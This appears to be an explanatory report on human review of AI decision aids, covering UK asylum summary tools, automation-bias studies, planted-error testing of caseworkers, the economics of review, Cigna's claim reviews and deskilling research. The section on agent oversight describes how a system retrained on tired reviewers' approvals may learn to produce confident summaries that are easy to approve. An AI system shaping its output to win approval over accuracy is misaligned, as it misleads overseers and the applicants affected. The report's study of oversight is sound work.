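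The dispute has so far mainly involved regulators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspectorate has asked the Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses its inspections for 2027. The Information Commission is investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received. In a separate case in July, a judge accused the department of refusing a Moroccan woman's claim on the basis of a document that AI had invented, but it isn't clear which software was responsible.

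The Home Office has promised updated evaluations. These will need to cover whatever model the tools use next, since OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January 2027. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but caseworkers might then become worse at noticing faulty summaries because they would see them less often.

### Experiments on noticing what is missing

Psychologists studied how people deal with incomplete lists long before language models existed. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. The full version named six kinds of cause and had a branch for all other problems, to which people assigned about 8% of failures. A second group saw a version without three of the named causes, including ignition faults. This group assigned 14% of failures to the last branch,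 rather than the roughly 47% expected if they had noticed what was missing.

Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake, although they knew that cars have an ignition. A caseworker is less well placed to notice an omission, because nobody knows in advance that an interview should mention a sealed shop.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested a machine's omissions more directly. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some of them had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. On a few occasions the aid failed to alert them, although the gauges showed the problem clearly. Students without the aid responded to 97% of these events, and students with it responded to 59%.

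Both groups had the same gauges, so the students with the aid had all the information they needed to do as well as the others. This is the best reason to doubt that giving a caseworker the transcript along with the summary is enough. The comparison is limited because the students had to watch several things at once and respond quickly, while a caseworker can reread a page. Professionals responsible for a person's safety may also take more care.

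In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages with the help of AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors were free to edit or rewrite any draft, but on average they missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Every doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. They had the full description of each patient, and six short cases are much less to read than an asylum file.

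The two medical studies mostly concern errors in what the AI wrote, which a reader can at least see. If doctors miss most of those errors, caseworkers seem unlikely to catch most omissions, but none of these experiments measured that. None used a long file in which the missing fact matters only in combination with another document. The experiments show that people with access to all the evidence can still follow an incomplete or mistaken aid, but not how often asylum caseworkers do so.

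### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The Home Office could measure this directly by planting known errors in test cases. Researchers would choose closed files, so that no applicant was at risk, in which two facts from different places change the outcome when combined. They would then prepare a summary of each file that leaves out one of the two facts. Caseworkers, divided into three groups, would decide the claims without knowing which files had been altered.

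| Group | What caseworkers receive | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Extract only | The summary | How often people suspect an omission with nothing to check it against |
| Full file only | The transcript and other documents | How often people find the connection unaided |
| Both | The summary and the full file | Whether the summary helps or distracts people who could find the connection themselves |

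The comparison between the last two groups matters most. Suppose caseworkers with only the file connect the shop to the country note in 80% of cases, and those who also have the summary do in 60%. The summary would have lowered the rate by 20 percentage points, even though everyone had the same evidence. If the group with the summary reached 85%, the summary would have helped, perhaps by leaving people more time for the rest of the file. The 2024 pilot already had these two groups, so to make this comparison the Home Office would only have had to leave some faulty summaries in.

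Researchers should count a catch only if the caseworker's written reasons connect the two facts, because someone can correctly grant a claim for the wrong reason. They also need files with good summaries for comparison. A caseworker who rejects 60% of the faulty summaries and 55% of the good ones is hardly telling them apart. A record of which pages caseworkers opened would separate those who never reached page 26 from those who read it but failed to see its importance, and the two problems need different remedies.

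The test wouldn't have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 60%, each group would need to review about 80 faulty files. Sixty caseworkers could provide that if each decided 20 files, four of them faulty. The number needed should be somewhat higher, because four results from one person are less informative than one result from each of four people. Detecting a smaller difference, between 80% and 70%, would take about 290 faulty files per group.

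Four faulty files in 20 is close to the failure rate specialists found after the rollout. If half the files were faulty, people would be unusually suspicious and their results would look better than their normal performance. Time also affects performance, so caseworkers should work to their normal targets. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which here would mean repeating the test after people had used the summaries for several months.

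Reviewers may catch planted errors more easily than the tool's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) provides a way to check this, developed for software security. Let b be the chance that the machine makes an error in a particular kind of case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is the average of b × t, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is positive when the machine and the reviewer tend to struggle with the same kinds of cases.

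For example, suppose half the interviews are straightforward. The tool leaves out something important in 2% of them, and caseworkers miss 10% of those omissions. The other half are long and confusing. The tool leaves out something important in 18% of them, and caseworkers miss 70% of those omissions. The average omission rate is 10% and the average of the two miss rates is 40%, so multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 4% of interviews have an unnoticed omission. The true figure is 6.4%, because most of the omissions are in the interviews where caseworkers are worst at finding them.

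Ghanem's measure is the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. Here it is 64% divided by 40%, or 1.6. A result near 1 would mean planted errors are a fair substitute for real ones, while one well above 1 would mean the test overstates how well caseworkers catch real errors. The Home Office already has the material for this comparison in the 9% of pilot summaries that specialists rejected and the 45 more they failed after the rollout. It could give these to caseworkers who haven't seen them and count how many they reject.

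## Whether full-case review saves time and stays effective

Regulators want a person to study the whole case, while most offices buy software to save staff time. How much time an office can save under full-case review depends on how much of the work is understanding the case. Suppose a caseworker needs 90 minutes to understand a case and 30 to decide it and write the decision. If software drafts the decision, a reviewer who must still understand everything spends the same 90 minutes on the file and another 10 checking the draft. The software saves 20 of the original 120 minutes, or about 17%.

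Better software can't increase this saving much, because even a draft that needed no checking would save only 30 minutes, or 25%. If the reviewer throws out one draft in ten and spends the usual 30 minutes replacing each rejected draft, the average saving falls from 20 minutes to 17.

The picture is very different for cases that are quick to understand and slow to write up.

| Minutes to understand | Minutes to decide and write | Minutes with software and full-case review | Saving |
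|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 100 | 17% |
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 42% |
| 20 | 100 | 30 | 75% |

Interdependent cases are probably nearer the top row, because the reviewer needs most of the file before they can judge any of it. To save more time on these cases, the reviewer would have to understand the case faster or understand less of it. To halve the time to 60 minutes, they would have to get through a file that normally takes 90 minutes in 50.

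Some of that could be a real gain, because software can put documents in date order, remove duplicates and find every mention of a name while the reviewer still sees all the facts. But reviews can also take less time because people skip pages, and the Home Office's asylum pilot did not rule this out. A manager who sets a target of 60 minutes per case may unintentionally make people read less.

An office that can reliably identify the simplest sixth of its cases could save as much time by routing those cases to software to decide alone as by having caseworkers review a draft in every case. Six cases take 600 minutes if a person reviews a draft in each, and also if the software decides one alone and caseworkers decide the other five without help.

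### Why businesses remove checks from the middle

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model the economic reasons a business would want fewer checks. They treat work as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can attempt it repeatedly, with a person checking each result, until an attempt succeeds. If each check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability q, the expected checking time is t/q.

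The business can also chain adjoining steps, so that the AI does several in a row and a person checks only the last output. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so the expected time is t divided by the product of the steps' success rates. Chaining makes failure more likely but needs one check instead of several.

Suppose software collects the records for a housing claim, works out the income and drafts the decision, and each check takes 10 minutes.

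| What the official checks | Expected minutes if each step succeeds 90% of the time | Expected minutes if each succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 33 | 60 |
| The records and the draft | 23 | 60 |
| Only the draft | 14 | 80 |

With reliable software, each extra checkpoint adds about 10 minutes. With unreliable software, checking only at the end wastes time, because the official keeps sending back work that went wrong at the start. As software improves, the office has more reason to remove the intermediate checks.

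An organization may even have reason to give AI steps that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 6 units of time for a step that AI gets right only 30% of the time, so doing it with AI would take about 12. AI is much more useful on the steps before and after. Giving each step to whichever does it faster takes 35.4 units in total, whereas having AI do all three in a row takes 15.6. In a housing office, the middle step might be a phone call to find out who lives in the house.

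The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the steps alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI and costs 28. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the business can chain them and the cost falls to about 24.

The researchers tested three predictions on two sets of data. One set came from O\*NET, a US database of occupations that lists about 18,000 tasks but not their order, so the researchers had a language model sequence them. The other came from a catalogue of business processes, with 13,482 steps in the order practitioners do them. Earlier research had labelled the tasks that AI could speed up, and records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude showed which tasks people used it for.

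The researchers first predicted that AI would do steps in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both were longer than in 1,000 random rearrangements, but most runs were still a single step. The researchers also predicted that people would be more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before or after. They tested this only in the occupations. Among 10,708 comparable tasks, AI use in a neighbouring task raised the likelihood by about 11 percentage points, or by 4 to 6 points after the researchers allowed for differences between occupations or kinds of work.

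Demirer and colleagues also expected less AI use where the steps suited to AI were scattered. They found this in the business processes but not in the occupations, where a language model had guessed the order of the steps. They describe all three results as associations, not proof of cause. The conversations are evidence only that people used Claude for a task, not that anyone checks just the last step of a chain.

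### Errors that pass the check

In this model, a person repeats each attempt until it succeeds, which assumes they recognise every failure. Suppose instead that the housing official who checks only the draft misses 40% of faulty drafts. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, 27% of drafts are faulty, and about 13% of the decisions the official approves are wrong.

The official also appears more productive, because they send fewer drafts back and so need 12 minutes per decision instead of 14. Someone who approved every draft would need 10 minutes, and an office that measured only speed would rank them as its best reviewer, even though 27% of their decisions would be wrong.

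The model also multiplies the success rates of separate steps, as if each step succeeded or failed independently. In the housing refusal, both steps would have passed if tested separately, although the decision was wrong. The true failure rate for interdependent cases can therefore be higher than the model's estimate.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking the last output takes the same time however long the chain is. For example, they say a report takes as much effort to verify if AI also ran the analysis behind it as if AI only wrote it up. They note that a little extra checking time for each step wouldn't change their results, provided it was less than the time needed to do the step separately. That condition may not hold in casework. If an official has to read the same documents to check who belongs to the household as to decide it, chaining that step saves almost no time.

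The model helps explain where an office can divide work without losing much time. In its long-run version, passing work from one employee to another takes time because the second person needs to learn what the first did and why. This takes less time at a natural break, such as a finished design, than in the middle of a task. The end of a separable group of requirements is also a natural break. If two officials share an interdependent case instead, both may need to do the 90 minutes of reading, which would raise the total time from 120 minutes to 210.

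### When partial automation is the cheapest choice

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect people to stay involved. AI becomes more accurate with more data, computing power and larger models, but each further improvement costs more than the last. At some point, paying people to do the remaining work is cheaper than making the AI good enough to do everything.

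Suppose an office spends 500,000 a year on staff for one kind of task. Software that does 80% of the work costs 150,000 a year, and software that does all of it costs 600,000.

| Share of work done by software | Total yearly cost for one office | Yearly cost per office if ten share the software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 80% | 250,000 | 115,000 |
| All | 600,000 | 60,000 |

Partial automation is the cheapest option for one office, but full automation becomes cheapest if ten offices share the cost of the software. In the paper's own results, which are less extreme, a system shared by many firms typically does the large majority of a task and leaves the rest to people.

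The researchers applied their model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting images, in 263 US occupations. They asked 3,778 workers and experts how accurate the work had to be, and used GPT-4o to break the tasks into parts. If each firm develops its own system, automation would be worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. They expect the same logic to apply to language models, but they measured it only for computer vision.

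The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Demirer and colleagues explain why a business would remove the people between AI steps, while Li and colleagues explain why it would keep people for tasks AI does badly. Neither group tries to determine how much a person needs to know about the rest of a case.

The answer to that question can reverse the result. In the example above, staff costs fall by 80% when software does 80% of the work, which is reasonable if the remaining work is independent of the rest. When the parts are interdependent, staff may have to understand the whole case before they can do any of the work. If they still need 100 minutes per case instead of 120, staff costs fall only to about 417,000. With the software, the office would pay 567,000, more than it paid before automating. Partial automation may also produce worse decisions than the staff or the software, whichever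 is better, would make alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found on average.

An office in this position could stop using the software, let it decide some cases alone, or keep both the software and the reviewer and spend less time on each review. Only the last option lets it claim both a saving and human oversight of every case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that the pressure to spend less time on review will grow. In its model, AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but people have limited time to check it, so a company can profit from releasing work that nobody has verified. The argument is theoretical, but a dispute over health insurance in the United States suggests what it could look like in practice.

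### Cigna's claim reviews

The insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The program flags claims in which the test or treatment doesn't match what Cigna considers acceptable for the diagnosis, according to a lawsuit cited by Healthcare Dive. Doctors then approve the refusals in batches. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that they did so without opening patients' files. According to ProPublica figures repeated in the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

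At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, which one doctor could do in less than three weeks. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours. Healthcare Dive also mentions an allegation that one medical director refused 60,000 claims. At five minutes each, those would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. So if the figures are right, the staff could not have given each claim a real review, however conscientious they were.

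Checking the diagnosis against the procedure compares only two facts. Suppose a patient's claim lists a routine diagnosis and an expensive scan, but an earlier test result in her file explains why her doctor ordered the scan. A reviewer with the file could see this in a few minutes, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on the claim can do little more than accept the mismatch that the program found.

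Cigna disputes this account, calling ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and saying that the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The company says the program doesn't use AI. A statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* describes the process as standard in the industry and similar to reviews by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

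NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that a federal court in California let the class action proceed on 31 March 2025. The ruling didn't settle whether the allegations are true, and even if they are, the review times don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. The plaintiffs' complaint is partly about honesty, because they say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to that complaint, since a simple matching rule can produce refusals faster than doctors can read files.

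High volume can also wear down reviewers who want to read everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw software that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the software's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were small and mainly collected opinions, so they don't show which approach catches more errors. In interdependent cases, concentrating on borderline results would miss a confident refusal like the one in the housing claim.

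### Whether reviewers lose the skill to review

Even if an office gives its reviewers the full 100 minutes, they may get worse at the job over the years because they no longer decide cases themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare and difficult situations in which they must step in. Bainbridge also pointed out that the people then monitoring automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience.

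The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software to highlight possible growths. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

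All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on the days without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

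On days with the software, the rate was 25.3%, which was also lower than in the months before the software was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that compared only days with and without the software would conclude that it raised detection by about 3 points. An office that wants to know how software has affected its reviewers therefore needs a measure of how well they decided before it was installed.

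The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed over the winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see other patients. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors might have looked less carefully. The average number of advanced growths per patient hardly changed. The largest falls were at the centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly be a return to normal after a good period. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

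*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A Norwegian trial had meanwhile produced a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using similar software, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

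| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, though, the trial can't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden some loss. Some of them performed only a few examinations in the last period.

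Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results are compatible. The Polish doctors still used the software on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once people work alone again. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without software didn't decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called that study a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to software.

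Like the Polish doctors and unlike the Norwegian ones, case reviewers keep using the software. They may be better off in other respects. A reviewer who spends 90 minutes on every file still practises finding and connecting facts, and loses practice mainly in deciding and giving reasons, whereas one who reads only the draft loses practice in all of these. This is a good argument for full-case review, although nobody has tested it on casework.

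### Oversight of agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. An agent carries out many steps by itself and may repeatedly ask its user for permission to continue. To answer well, the user has to follow the plan, judge the current step and foresee its consequences, often while pursuing a goal of their own. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who face many such requests tend to stop paying attention to what they approve.

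The slogan overstates the evidence. Many of the studies in the paper concern people who use AI to write essays or code, not people whose job is to check it, and some of the evidence is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. This difference shows that overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people permanently lose the ability to do it.

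Their argument about training is more worrying. Developers often use people's approval to train a system. If reviewers approve work because they are tired, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Suppose a benefits office retrains its software on approved decisions. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong and the reviewers correct 40. The other 60, including any with errors in how the parts fit together, go into the training data as correct decisions, and the next version may learn to repeat their errors.

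### Ways to keep reviewers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, regularly do some work without AI, and rotate between tasks or between aided and unaided work. It is easy to estimate how much time two of these measures would take for ten of the 120-minute cases. In the table, the assumed time for writing down a provisional decision and a short reason is 10 minutes.

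| Arrangement | Minutes for ten cases | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 1,200 | none |
| Review ten drafts | 1,000 | 17% |
| Review nine drafts and decide one case unaided | 1,020 | 15% |
| Record a judgment before seeing each of ten drafts | 1,100 | 8% |
| Record a judgment on nine, and decide one unaided | 1,110 | 7.5% |

Recording a judgment before seeing the draft uses up half of the time saved, but it has the clearest purpose. It stops the draft from shaping the reviewer's view of the case, as AI estimates shaped the radiologists' views in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. It also records how often the reviewer and the software disagree. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on AI, but users tended to dislike those designs. The method would probably fail if reviewers had only a few seconds per case, because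 they could only guess.

Unaided practice takes much less time. The unaided cases can also serve as a re-decision audit if the office picks them at random and has the software decide them too, without showing the reviewer its decisions. But the evidence that practice preserves skill is weak. In the Polish study, doctors worked without the software in 47% of examinations after its introduction, far more than one in ten, and their detection rate still fell. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If they are right, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill, and extra practice might not help unless someone also told them what they had missed.

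The Polish result also counts against rotation, because the centres alternated between days with and without the software. Longer periods without it might work better. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using it altogether, but that trial didn't test how long a break needs to be. Rotating between different tasks may still reduce boredom and fatigue.

An office can also watch for signs that reviews are becoming superficial. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Tracking times would expose an average of 1.2 seconds, but not a reviewer who leaves a file open while doing something else. Staff also have good reason to worry that managers will use the figures to judge their performance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They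 also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking, which would address a cause of superficial review.

None of these measures helps people who never acquired the skill. Catalini and colleagues warn that automating junior work removes the experience from which future reviewers learn. The Norwegian trial gives some support to this concern, because inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the software but showed no significant lasting improvement after it was gone. A new caseworker who starts by reviewing drafts might produce good decisions for months without learning to make them on their own.

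The office could have new staff decide cases without drafts at first. This would reduce the time saved most where people don't stay long, as in the UK asylum service, where caseworkers typically leave after about 11 months. If they worked without drafts for the first three months, the software would save time in only the other eight, and the 17% saving would shrink to about 12%.
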